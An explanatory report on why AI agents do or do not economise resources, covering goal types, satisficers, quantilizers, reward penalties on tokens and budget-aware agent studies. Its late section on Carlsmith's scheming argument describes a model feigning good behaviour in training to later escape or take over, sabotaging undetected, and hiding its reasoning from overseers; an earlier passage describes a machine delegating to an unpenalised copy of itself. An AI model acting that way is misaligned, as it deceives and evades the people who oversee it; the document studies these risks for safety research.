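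A machine can use enormous amounts of resources on a modest goal. It may also keep using them after reaching the goal, because it may never become certain that it has finished.

### Four kinds of goal

Goals differ in how much an agent gains from having more of a resource.

| Kind of goal | Example | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Make as many items as possible | The number of items |
| Threshold | Make 100 items | 1 if there are at least 100, otherwise 0 |
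| Set-point | Keep a room between 19 and 21 °C | 1 for each hour within the range, 0 for each hour outside it |
| Deadline or budget | Make 100 items by noon, or with at most 500 kWh | 1 if the items exist and the limit holds, otherwise 0 |

A machine with an open-ended goal of making items can turn every unit of input it saves into more of them, so every input keeps a positive shadow price however much of it the machine has. Omohundro's argument fits this case best.

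With a threshold goal of 100 items, the machine gains a great deal from the resources it needs to make the 100th item and nothing from resources for a 101st. If it has more than enough to make 100 items for certain, it has no reason to save the surplus.

A set-point goal, such as keeping a room at 20 °C, never ends, but more is not better either. A room at 30 °C fails as badly as a room at 10 °C. This kind of goal does not make a machine efficient, because the machine can hold the room at exactly 20 °C by running a heater and an air conditioner against each other all day. It would have a reason to turn one of them off if the power came from a tank of fuel that had to last the winter. The need to save fuel would then come from the size of the tank and the length of the winter.

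A deadline makes time scarce only when the machine might miss it. If a job takes three hours and the machine has six, it gains nothing by finishing in two. A budget works the same way for energy or money.

### A hundred items

Suppose a machine has to make 100 items, and its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Plan P uses one unit of some resource and succeeds with probability 0.99. Plan Q uses 1,000 units, perhaps for spare machinery and a second production line, and succeeds with probability 0.999.

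A maximiser, which picks the option with the highest expected utility, chooses Q. It uses a thousand times as many units to raise its chance of success by less than one percentage point. Its utility function does not count units, so using more of them does not lower its utility, though the choice looks absurd to most people.

If each unit has a cost of *k* in utility, P is worth 0.99 − *k* and Q is worth 0.999 − 1,000*k*. The two are equal when

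*k* = 0.009 ÷ 999 ≈ 0.000009

The machine therefore chooses P only if saving a unit is worth more to it than about nine millionths of the value of the whole job. Almost any other use for the units would exceed this threshold. If the machine also had a thousand similar orders waiting, each worth as much as the first, it could use the 1,000 units to carry out plan P a thousand times and expect to complete 990 orders. A unit would then be worth 0.99 of an order, about 110,000 times the threshold. But with only one order and nothing else to do, a unit is worth only what it adds to the chance of completing that order.

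A designer could set a budget instead. If the budget is 500 units, the machine has to choose P. If it is 1,000, the machine chooses Q and uses all of it. A budget limits waste but gives the machine no reason to use less than the limit, so the designer has to know roughly how much the job should take.

### Checking without end

Bostrom doubts that the machine would stop once the 100 items exist. His example is an agent that maximises expected utility and whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to verify that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It could then test them again in case it had missed a mistake. Each round of tests helps less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility.

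If there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the items, and each check finds and corrects nine faults in ten, the chance falls to 0.1% after one check and 0.01% after two. The first three checks lower it by 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 percentage points, and the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero.

This weakens the earlier conclusion that a capped goal brings the shadow price down to zero, which depended on the machine being certain that it had reached the cap. If one more unit of a resource always makes the machine a little more certain, it always has a use for another unit and a reason not to waste any, since a wasted unit could have gone toward another check. To an outsider, such a machine would seem both efficient and absurdly wasteful, because it would try to use as little as possible on each check but would run millions of them.

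The argument holds only if checking does not itself reduce the machine's utility, as Bostrom says himself. If each check took away 0.001 of utility, the machine in the example would check once and stop, because the second check would add only 0.0009.

Further checks must also be able to find something new. If the machine counts its items with a faulty camera, it will get the same wrong number every time. It might then build a different camera, which would use more resources, but it cannot keep inventing tests forever whose errors are unrelated to the errors of every earlier test.

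The way a computer stores numbers could end the checking sooner. The standard 64-bit format rounds a probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1, and the machine in the example would reach that probability after fifteen checks. A program that recorded the chance of failure instead of the chance of success would avoid this problem, so a programmer who wanted the machine to stop should not rely on this rounding.

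### Good enough

Another way to make a machine stop is to change how it chooses. In 1955, the American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described people who do not compare all their options. Somebody selling a house, for example, may decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises that price if good offers come in easily and lowers it if none come. A year later, Simon called this "satisficing", and an agent that chooses this way is a satisficer.

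A satisficer differs from a maximiser with a threshold goal in where the threshold applies. The maximiser's threshold is part of its goal, so it still maximises the probability of having 100 items. The satisficer applies its threshold to its options and accepts any plan whose expected utility is high enough. If the threshold is 0.95, it can make the items, calculate a 99% probability that it has 100, and stop.

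With a threshold of 0.95, the satisficer may take either P or Q. If it examines small plans before large ones, it will find P and stop, but if it examines plans in random order, it is as likely to find Q first. Raising the threshold to 0.995 makes this worse, because only Q is then acceptable. Satisficing saves the effort of looking for better options, but not the resources that the chosen option consumes.

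Economists have objected to Simon that satisficing is just maximising by an agent that counts the cost of search. A seller who loses money every week the house is empty should accept a lower offer, and a good enough mathematician could work out how low. Simon answered that people usually lack the information or the computing power for that calculation, so they need a rule they can follow without it.

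Armstrong raised a different objection in 2011, about machines that can alter themselves. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes does not. Having a maximiser at work therefore gives at least as much expected utility as having a satisficer, unless others treat maximisers worse. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its threshold, turning itself into a maximiser reaches the threshold too. This may be easier than the original plan, since the satisficer only has to change its rule of choice and can leave the rest to its new self. A machine that was supposed to stop at 95% could become one that chooses Q and checks its items indefinitely.

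This shows only that a satisficer may become a maximiser. The satisficer has no preference for the plan with the higher expected utility, so it has no more reason to rewrite itself than to carry out P. Which one it does depends on the order in which it considers them. A designer can make the rewrite unlikely by putting ordinary plans first, but the threshold itself excludes neither the rewrite nor Q.

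### Choosing at random from the better plans

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a rule for choosing actions that deals with this indifference. Her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human worker would choose it. The machine ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities.

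Suppose that, of every 1,000 plans human workers would use for the 100 items, ten resemble Q, 600 resemble P, and 390 are careless plans that use one unit and succeed 90% of the time. With *q* = 0.1, the machine keeps the best 100 plans, ten like Q and ninety like P, so it has a 10% chance of choosing Q and a 90% chance of choosing P. Its chance of success is about 99.1%, compared with 95.5% for the human workers.

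A quantilizer can choose any action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. It follows that for any kind of harm or cost,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution

In the example, people use about 11 units on average, so the quantilizer can use at most 110. It uses about 101, while a maximiser uses 1,000. The bound holds even for costs that nobody has thought to measure.

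Nothing in the quantilizer's goal favors saving units. It is fairly economical because it copies people, who may have been thrifty because units were expensive for them. If the records came from a factory where units were free, the base distribution might contain many more plans like Q, and the quantilizer would waste units too.

The main objection is that the method depends on the base distribution, and nobody knows what a normal worker would do on a task that people have never done. A low *q* also removes the protection. At *q* = 0.01, the machine in the example keeps only the ten plans like Q and behaves like a maximiser. If the machine quantilizes each step of a plan separately, the factors of 1/*q* multiply, so with *q* = 0.1 a harmful sequence of three steps can become up to a thousand times as likely as it was among people. The designer can avoid this by having the machine choose among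 whole plans, but then needs to know how likely people are to follow each one.

### A button that can wait

A machine with a modest goal may do too much, but there is also a danger that it does nothing. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another MIRI researcher, described the procrastination paradox, in which an agent must eventually do something but loses nothing by putting it off.

In a simple example, a machine has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. On Monday, it considers waiting. Its Tuesday self will have the same goal and abilities, so it expects that self to make sure the button gets pressed. Waiting therefore seems as good as pressing, and the machine waits. On Tuesday, it reasons the same way about Wednesday. If it settles every tie by waiting, it never presses the button.

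In Yudkowsky's version, the machine acts on proofs, and it waits because it can prove that its later self will only do things that lead to the goal. It is wrong to trust its later self in this way, because its confidence each day depends on its confidence the next day, and it never takes the action that would justify that confidence.

A machine that compares complete plans can avoid the problem, because "wait every day" has a utility of 0 and "press on Monday" has a utility of 1. The problem also arises only if there is no last day. If the machine knows that Friday is the last day, it may wait until Friday, but it will press the button then. If waiting lowers expected utility even slightly, the machine will press at once. For example, if it has a 0.1% chance of breaking down each night, waiting until Tuesday lowers its chance of success from 1 to 0.999. The discounting usually used in reinforcement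 learning has the same effect.

Time is so abundant for the machine that another day is worth nothing to it, and it wastes time without limit. Trying to save something else can make this worse. Suppose pressing the button takes electricity, which gets 1% cheaper every day, and the machine aims to spend as little as possible. It now has a positive reason to wait, and no day is the best one for pressing because the next is always cheaper. Sandberg's civilisation avoids this problem only because the sky eventually stops cooling.

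### Acceptable and better

Steunebrink and colleagues call a machine's behaviour acceptable if its use of each resource stays below a set threshold, such as a deadline for time or a budget for energy. A machine that crosses any of its thresholds has failed at its goal. They consider acceptable behaviour better when it uses less of these resources, and they argue that every machine should be driven to keep getting better.

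They give two reasons: all resources are ultimately limited, and people have a lot of work for machines to do, using resources that machines and people share. Both are reasonable grounds for an owner to want a machine that uses fewer resources. If the machine finishes the 100 items with half its energy budget, the owner can use the rest for another job or to heat the office. But the machine's goal, as described, includes only the items and the budget, and neither reason shows that using less would serve that goal.

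Steunebrink and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they conclude that designers should implement the drive to become better as an "intrinsic motivation". In this report's terms, they want efficiency to be a final goal. Designers would not need to add the drive if it followed from having any goal under a limit.

Adding a drive for efficiency is not simple either. Plans P and Q are both acceptable under a budget of 1,000 units, and P uses far fewer, but Q is more likely to succeed. The machine therefore needs a weight for each unit, just as the delivery robot needed one for each hour. If the designers set the weight too low, the drive changes nothing, and if they set it too high, the machine makes no items at all because that saves the most units. The safest approach is to use the drive only to choose between plans that are about equally likely to succeed.

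When their machine runs out of goals, it switches to what they call play, in which it explores out of curiosity and sets itself new challenges that it can learn from. They want someone to supervise this, because a curious machine could damage itself or pursue things unrelated to its purpose. If it has time left while it is disconnected for the night, it invents tasks for the next day's play. Such a machine always has a use for its time, even when its users have nothing for it to do.

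### Paying for every thought

Seeking efficiency can also restrain an AI. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, an essay on an AI safety forum, considers what would happen if a machine's utility function penalised its own thinking. An embedded agent is one whose thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip. Its goal can therefore refer to that process, like anything else in the world.

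The essay explains the idea with a machine that sells tickets. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A player can buy as many as they like, and at the end is paid the value of the best one. If the best ticket so far has the value *x*, another ticket has a chance of 1 − *x* of beating it, and beats it by (1 − *x*)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − *x*)²/2. If each ticket costs *c*, the player should stop when

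*x* > 1 − √(2*c*)

If each ticket costs 0.02, the player should stop at the first ticket above 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. If each costs 0.125, the player should stop at the first ticket above 0.5. If tickets are free, the player should keep going until getting exactly 1.

If the machine chooses among plans instead of tickets, and faces a penalty on computing instead of a price, it behaves like a satisficer. It takes the first plan above a certain value, and a higher penalty lowers that value. But it is still maximising its expected utility, which now includes the penalty. According to the essay, such a machine might therefore have no reason to rewrite itself as a maximiser. This is an advantage over the satisficers in Armstrong's argument.

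The penalty could also make the machine stop when its work is done. Once the benefit of further checking is smaller than the penalty for the computation it requires, the machine does best by using as little computation as possible, and the essay suggests that it might even switch itself off. If the work is too hard or the penalty too high, it might give up at the start.

A penalty on thinking saves only computation. A machine that thought of Q before P would find that hardly any improvement was possible and go ahead with Q, using 1,000 units to avoid a few seconds of thought. According to the essay, designers would in practice penalise all of a machine's computing, because deciding is hard to separate from acting. The penalty would then also favour simple plans, whether or not they were good.

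A more serious objection is that a machine penalized only for its own computing could pass its calculations to another computer. One commenter on the essay asked why the machine would not build a copy of itself without the penalty, since its goal is only to limit its own thinking. It is difficult to write a penalty that covers everything the machine delegates but excludes, for example, all the thinking that people will do in future as a result of its actions.

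The essay accepts that any real penalty would have gaps of this kind, but argues that even a poor penalty may partly protect against its own gaps. Before the machine has delegated anything, the penalty still applies to its thinking, so it takes the first plan that is good enough. If many such plans are ordinary and few involve delegating, it will probably choose an ordinary one and not discover the gap.

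This protection wears off. If the machine has a 1% chance of escaping the penalty at each step, it has a 63% chance of having escaped after 100 steps and a 99% chance after 500. A partial escape also reduces the penalty on thinking, so the machine searches harder and becomes more likely to escape completely. The essay warns that the machine's behaviour could change suddenly from mild to extreme. Another commenter proposed penalizing the machine's use of negentropy instead of computing time or energy, so that the machine would be "genuinely bounded". That would make delegation harder to hide, because every computer that erases information uses negentropy, but the designer would still have to decide whose use to count.

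The brake may therefore suit a machine that runs for a short time better than one that runs for years. According to the essay, a straightforward version would probably not produce stable mild behaviour.

### Can language models tell when they have enough?

The machines in these arguments follow their goals exactly, but existing AI systems may not. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, can pursue goals for which more is not always better. They ran ten trials of a hundred steps with each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model received a short text with the current state and its reward, and replied with one or two whole numbers for how much to consume or harvest. It could also see the earlier messages in the trial.

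There were four tasks:

- In a homeostasis task, the model had to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. Consuming raised the quantity, and if it was too high the model could only wait.
- A harder version had two such quantities, each independent of the other.
- In a task with diminishing returns, the model divided up to ten units per step between two objectives, and each further unit for an objective brought less reward than the last.
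- In a sustainability task, the model harvested potatoes from a field in which more grew back if it left more behind, up to a fixed maximum.

Both models rarely failed with one quantity. With two, they often managed at first and then began to consume far more of one than they needed. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about forty steps, then let one of them climb until it was 227 above its target of 100. In another, it raised its consumption of one quantity by five units at almost every step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units per step, and that quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target, while the other stayed close to its own.

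The prompt for this task described the supply as unlimited, so scarcity gave the models no reason to hold back. They should still have done so because of the set-point, since the rewards fell when a quantity went too high.

In the task with diminishing returns, both models tended to put everything into one objective. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial by dividing its ten units fairly evenly, but from step 11 onwards it gave all ten to the first objective and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If each objective's value grew with the logarithm of its total, another unit would have been worth seven times as much to the second objective as to the first, contrary to Omohundro's resource balance principle. Telling the models in the prompt that balance was beneficial improved performance, but some trials still failed. With this hint, GPT-4o mini ended one trial with totals of 125 and 1,105.

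The models made opposite mistakes with the potatoes. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much and slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the field fill up to its maximum of 20 and then harvested two, three and four potatoes in rotation. The field returned to 20 even after a harvest of four, so GPT-4o mini could have taken four every time and collected a third more. It was too frugal here, although it was far too greedy in another task.

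Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often each failure occurred. They wanted to describe the kinds of failure, and published the logs so that others could count. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures begin at different steps and a model that favours the first objective in one trial and the second in the next would look balanced on average. These are good reasons for showing individual trials, but a count of failed trials would have avoided both problems. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the most dramatic trials were typical. According to the post, some trials succeeded to the end.

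The experiments ran very few trials on two small models from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what larger and newer systems would do. Pihlakas and Kuriakose revised the paper in February 2026, but it still covers only these two models. They plan to add a task with complementary goods, such as left and right shoes, where a surplus of one is almost worthless without the other.

The researchers compare the failures to those of a "runaway optimiser", a machine that pursues one thing without limit. One of their explanations is that the models' training adds different rewards together in fixed proportions. If the rewards for two objectives are added together, pursuing only one can yield as much reward as pursuing both, and a model that learned to do this would neglect diminishing returns. Another explanation is that the models imitate their own recent answers. A model that has just written 20,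 25 and 30 may write 35 to continue the series, regardless of the current level of the quantity it is supposed to control. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours this second explanation, but leaves open why the failures appear only with two objectives.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If its supply ran low, a model with a learned tendency to maximise one thing might look for more resources elsewhere, while a model that was only continuing a series probably would not. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the models do not strictly need the earlier messages for these tasks, so researchers could rerun the trials without those messages. If the runaway consumption stopped, imitation would be the more likely cause.

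## How training puts pressure for efficiency into AI systems

Most of the machines in these examples calculate whether a saving would serve their goal. Existing AI systems get much of their behaviour from training, which can make a system economical even if it never does such a calculation. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, an algorithm scores the result with a number called the reward, and the algorithm then adjusts the program to make highly rewarded behaviour more common. If using more of a resource lowers the reward, the program tends to learn to use less of it, so training does what the designer did for the quick mail sorter.

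If the reward does not depend on how much of a resource the program uses, training puts no pressure on the program to use less of it, however much the owner pays for it.

### What a reward rule charges for

Suppose a robot can finish a task in 10 steps or in 100. Its reward depends on the rule its designers chose:

| Rule | Finished in 10 steps | Finished in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for finishing | 1 | 1 |
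| 1 for finishing, discount factor 0.99 | about 0.90 | about 0.37 |
| 1 for finishing, minus 0.01 per step | 0.90 | 0 |

A discount factor multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99ⁿ after *n* steps. A discount or a penalty for each step favours speed, but without either the robot loses nothing by being slow.

The discount and the per-step penalty have different effects when a task is very long. If the robot needs 150 steps, its discounted reward is still about 0.22, but its total with the per-step penalty is −0.5. If it could earn 0 by giving up at the start, it would learn to give up under the per-step penalty and to carry on under the discount. The rules also differ if the robot has to do something that brings a one-time penalty of 1. With the discount, that penalty counts as 0.90 after 10 steps and only 0.37 after 100, so the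 robot learns to put it off. The per-step penalty gives it a reason not to delay.

Neither rule makes the robot save energy or money. If it can finish in 10 steps with 1 kWh or in nine steps with 50 kWh, the nine-step route earns more under both rules, so training will teach it to use an extra 49 kWh to save one step. The designers could prevent this by also deducting 0.001 for each kilowatt-hour. Under the rule that deducts for each step, the slower route would then earn 0.899 and the faster one 0.86.

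What counts as a step also matters. If a step is a movement of the robot's arm and the program can compute without limit between movements, neither rule penalizes thinking. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so designers can penalize thinking according to the number of tokens the model writes while working on a problem.

### A model that learned to write more

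*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to reason without penalizing long responses. The model answered questions in mathematics, programming and logic, writing out its working before each answer. It earned a reward for a correct answer and for putting the working and the answer in the required format. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Over the same period, its responses grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds or thousands of tokens per problem, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other methods.

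The scarcity view predicts this, since working longer could help the model find the right answer and did not lower its reward. The company limited responses to 32,768 tokens for most of the training, then doubled the limit after step 8,200 of 10,400. Both the length of the responses and the model's performance jumped, so the earlier limit had been constraining the model. The limit gave the model a reason to finish within it but not to finish any sooner, because a correct answer earned the same reward after 30,000 tokens as after 300.

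DeepSeek-AI attributes the growth to the model's own adaptation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that part of such growth can come from the training formula. The company used a method called GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. Each answer gets a score called its advantage:

*A* = (*R* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

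Here *R* is the answer's own reward. Training makes the tokens in that answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO divides this effect by the number of tokens in the answer.

Suppose two wrong answers to different questions both have an advantage of −1, which is divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Each token gets a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer, but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less strongly than each token of a short one. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, because their tokens get a larger push upwards.

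Liu and colleagues removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. They trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on mathematics problems with each formula. Responses lengthened under both formulas while rewards rose. Under the original formula, they kept lengthening even as improvement slowed, which the corrected formula largely prevented. In tests, wrong answers were much shorter with the corrected formula, and accuracy was about the same.

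The corrected formula only removes an accidental advantage for long wrong answers; it does not penalize length itself. Responses still grow somewhat longer during training, as one would expect if working through a problem at length helps. The experiment used a far smaller model than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so it does not show how much of the growth in that model's response length came from the formula.

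Others have found the same bias but disagree about its importance. *RL in Name Only*, a 2025 analysis of this kind of training, found that models that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models that learned only from correct ones. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias pushes a model towards short answers if it is usually right and towards long ones if it is usually wrong. The paper concludes that these two effects roughly balance under GRPO and the overall effect is not very significant, although it is stronger under a related method called GSPO.

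Nobody seems to have intended this incentive. Liu and colleagues found the same division in five widely used programs for PPO, an older training method whose published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where all the texts are the same length and the division is harmless.

DeepSeek-AI describes an accident of the opposite kind, suggesting that PPO may penalise length and keep responses from growing. PPO usually deducts a little reward at every token if the model has moved away from an earlier version of itself, and these deductions add up. If they average 0.0001 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens loses 0.1 and one of 10,000 tokens loses 1. GRPO applies the same kind of correction outside the reward, so it avoids this penalty. A designer therefore has to read the training code as well as the stated reward to know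 what a system will use sparingly.

### Thirteen ways to add two and three

DeepSeek-AI also trained a more polished model, DeepSeek-R1, which uses fewer tokens on simple problems than on complex ones. But the company acknowledges that the model still sometimes reasons too much about simple questions, which researchers call overthinking. The model's helpfulness reward depended only on the final summary the user reads, so extra reasoning did not lower that reward either.

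In December 2024, Xingyu Chen and colleagues measured overthinking in several reasoning models. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, produced 13 separate solutions when asked to add two and three. On this question, reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary language models to reach the same answer.

Endless checking could be rational for a machine that loses nothing by using more tokens, as it was for Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. But a model may also check its work out of habit. Liu and colleagues found that more self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Training that does not penalize useless checks puts little pressure on the model to stop making them.

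The simplest remedy is a length penalty, which deducts a fixed amount from the reward for each token:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − *c* × (number of tokens)

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, each token deducts *c* = 0.0001 points, and the model can write either 500 or 3,000 tokens. The extra 2,500 tokens lower the reward by 0.25, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 25 percentage points. The model should stop at 500 tokens on an easy question, where the extra tokens might raise that chance from 90% to 95%, but continue on a hard one, where they might raise it from 20% to 60%. If *c* were 0.001, it would do better to stop at 500 tokens in both cases, because the extra tokens would deduct 2.5 points, more than a correct answer is worth.

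Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used a different kind of penalty for its model Kimi k1.5 in January 2025. It compared the length of each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If *L* is the answer's length, and *L*min and *L*max are the shortest and longest in the group, the adjustment for a correct answer is

0.5 − (*L* − *L*min) ÷ (*L*max − *L*min)

For correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the reward adjustments are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning at the start of training, so it phased the penalty in.

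This rule rewards shorter answers however short they already are, because it scores each answer against the model's other attempts. If the model shortens its answers to between 100 and 300 tokens, the longest still loses half a point and the shortest still gains half a point. The gap between them was 2,000 tokens before and is now 200, so each extra token lowers the score ten times as much. The penalty per token therefore depends on how much the attempts differ in length, and does not reflect the money or time a token takes from anyone.

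Moonshot also made a short-answer version of the model by combining the penalty with a lower maximum length. On the hard problems of the 2024 AIME, it averaged 3,272 tokens per question and scored 60.8%, while the full model used more tokens and scored 77.5%. The loss of accuracy might be smaller on questions where the full model had been repeating itself.

Two months later, Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a model called L1 to use the number of tokens requested in the question. They reduced its reward by a fixed amount for each token above or below that number. If the deduction is 0.0003 per token and the question asks for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer with 600 earns 0.88 and one with 1,000 earns 1. Because finishing early lowers the reward, this rule teaches the model to match the requested length rather than to economise. A second version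 treated the number as a maximum. L1 was more accurate when it had more tokens, and it also adjusted its length on types of question not included in this training.

### Agents that see the price

AI systems can use up other things besides tokens. An agent is a language model that also takes actions, called tool calls, such as searching the web or querying a paid database. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 gave agents budgets or prices. Agents that saw prices generally spent much less, but they were not good at deciding what was worth paying for.

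Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, ran 765 tasks in which each agent had a budget of 50 units and about twenty tools to choose from. They set the price of each tool at random between 5 and 50 units. Some agents were told nothing about cost, while others saw the prices and their spending so far.

| Model | Average spending, prices hidden | Average spending, prices shown | Within budget, prices hidden | Within budget, prices shown |
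|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 102.1 | 43.4 | 34.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 145.8 | 38.1 | 24.7% | 87.6% |

Without prices, the agents could not know which calls were expensive, so their high spending does not show that they were indifferent to cost. Once they saw the prices, they saved mostly by making fewer calls. GPT-4.1 mini's average price per call fell only from 28.2 to 24.2 units, so it must have made roughly half as many calls, down from about 3.6 to 1.8 per task.

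The agents could have saved more, as Liu and colleagues showed with a planner that predicts what the rest of a task will cost and blocks calls that would exceed the budget. With the planner, GPT-4.1 mini spent 24.9 units on average and solved 63.8% of the tasks, compared with 30.9% when the model was given only the prices. The planner also accounts for the chance that a call will fail. If a call costs 10 units and works a quarter of the time, repeating it until it succeeds costs 40 units on average, so a tool that costs 30 units and always works is cheaper.

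Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that agents can also use too little of their budget. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard questions to research on the web, with separate limits on searches and page visits. When they raised each limit from 30 to 100, the agent's average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. It often stopped with plenty of searches left because it concluded that it had found an answer or was stuck.

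The researchers then added a note after every tool call with the remaining budget and advice on how to use it. With a maximum of ten, the agent answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, about as many as with a maximum of 100 and no note, at 31.3% lower cost. An agent with the same maximum of ten and no note answered 10.3% correctly, but it also spent less, 5.2 cents per question instead of 6.8. So the note seems to have helped the agent use the budget it had, rather than simply making it spend less, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the information from that of the advice.

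In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined whether individual tool calls were worth making. They had seven models describe people, places and other things that users had asked chatbots about. Each model did this without web search, with compulsory web search, and with the choice of whether to search. When GPT-5.5 could choose, it searched for 32% of the items and scored 0.85, the same as when it never searched. With perfect hindsight, it could have searched for 39% and scored 0.94, though no real system could be sure of reaching that score. So it searched nearly the right number of times, but often for the wrong items. Two of the smaller models did not choose item by item, since Llama 3.2 searched every time and Mistral 3.1 never searched.

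Forcing another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to search also worsened 32% of the descriptions that were already accurate without help. In some tests, Wu and colleagues told the models prices and budgets. The models reacted unevenly, sometimes in the wrong direction, and often exceeded the budgets.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EcoAgent-Bench*, came closest to testing whether a constraint binds. Each local document search used 18 units of an agent's budget, each web search used 70, and each use of a deep research tool used 260. Some questions could be answered with a search that used fewer units, while others required deep research. On the first kind, Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the budget 74% and 99% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake and never used the deep research tool on 115 questions that required it.

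One of those questions asked which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. GPT-5.4 used 228 of its 480 units on local and web searches, then stopped without an answer. A simple script that went straight to deep research used 322 units and got the answer, Marvel, though it had access to the answer key once it reached the right source. Over the whole test, GPT-5.4 used the fewest units on average of the three models in this setting, but the most per correct answer.

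The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different budgets, some too small for deep research and some large enough. If a small budget had been the reason it didn't use the tool, it should have started using it when the budget was large enough. But its rate of using more expensive help rose only from 0% to 3%. Someone who saw only the small-budget results might have thought GPT-5.4 was carefully economising, but it used more expensive help almost as rarely when the budget was large enough for deep research.

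Saving tokens also requires knowing when to abandon a hopeless task. *BAGEN* (2026) tested whether models could recognise such a task partway through by having them give either an estimated range or the answer "impossible". On a search task, GPT-5.2 stopped none of the 41 attempts that went on to fail, so it saved no tokens. It also didn't stop any attempts that went on to succeed.

Many agents therefore respond to prices, but often poorly. This behavior is hard to trace to their training because the developers of most of these models publish little about what they reward. A developer may have penalized token use, tool calls or neither.

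### Charging for thoughts inside the model

Training might also favour systems that do less reasoning internally. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether an AI might behave well during training to gain power later. Such a schemer has to reason about things that an honest model can ignore. It must work out that good behaviour now will help it later, and it must keep checking whether it is time to escape or take over. If it also sabotages its work, it has to work out how to avoid getting caught.

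Carlsmith describes two ways in which training could select against thinking about escape. Such thinking might leave the model with less capacity for its task and so lower its reward. Or the training algorithm might tend to produce models that need less computation, even if the extra computation does not affect the reward.

Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a model that can carry out 10,000 steps of computation in sequence for each input. If a schemer takes ten steps to decide to behave well before starting its task, the decision uses 0.1% of the available computation. A schemer's goal could be simpler to represent than an honest model's, but Carlsmith estimates that this would reduce the parameters needed by only about 0.0001%. He therefore thinks the extra reasoning is probably the larger factor, though he calls the calculation initial and hazy.

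The main weakness of the argument is that most language models do a fixed amount of computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was based, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, whatever the task. A schemer's extra reasoning therefore does not make a token take longer or use more computation. It can lower the reward only if it displaces something useful, and it need not do so if part of the model's capacity is idle. Carlsmith himself mentions that a model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or remember its decision instead of making it again for every token.

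A length penalty does lower the reward for extra reasoning if the model has to write it down. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per token and a schemer needs 50 additional tokens per answer. Its reward then falls by 0.005. Carlsmith worries that differences this small could get lost in the noise of training. If the model is right half the time, the rewards for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, a hundred times the deduction. But averaging over 10,000 answers reduces the random error to 0.005, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced more than five million answers during training. A small penalty could therefore have an effect over a long training run, provided the model sometimes leaves out the extra tokens, so that training can compare answers with and without them.

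The same penalty would give a model a reason to scheme without writing its reasoning down, since the penalty applies only to tokens. If the model could fit the extra reasoning into the fixed computation behind each token, it would avoid the 0.005 penalty and leave less for its overseers to read. Whether it could do this depends on how much reasoning fits into that computation, which is an assumption in Carlsmith's estimate, not a measurement.

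### A habit, a subgoal or a final goal

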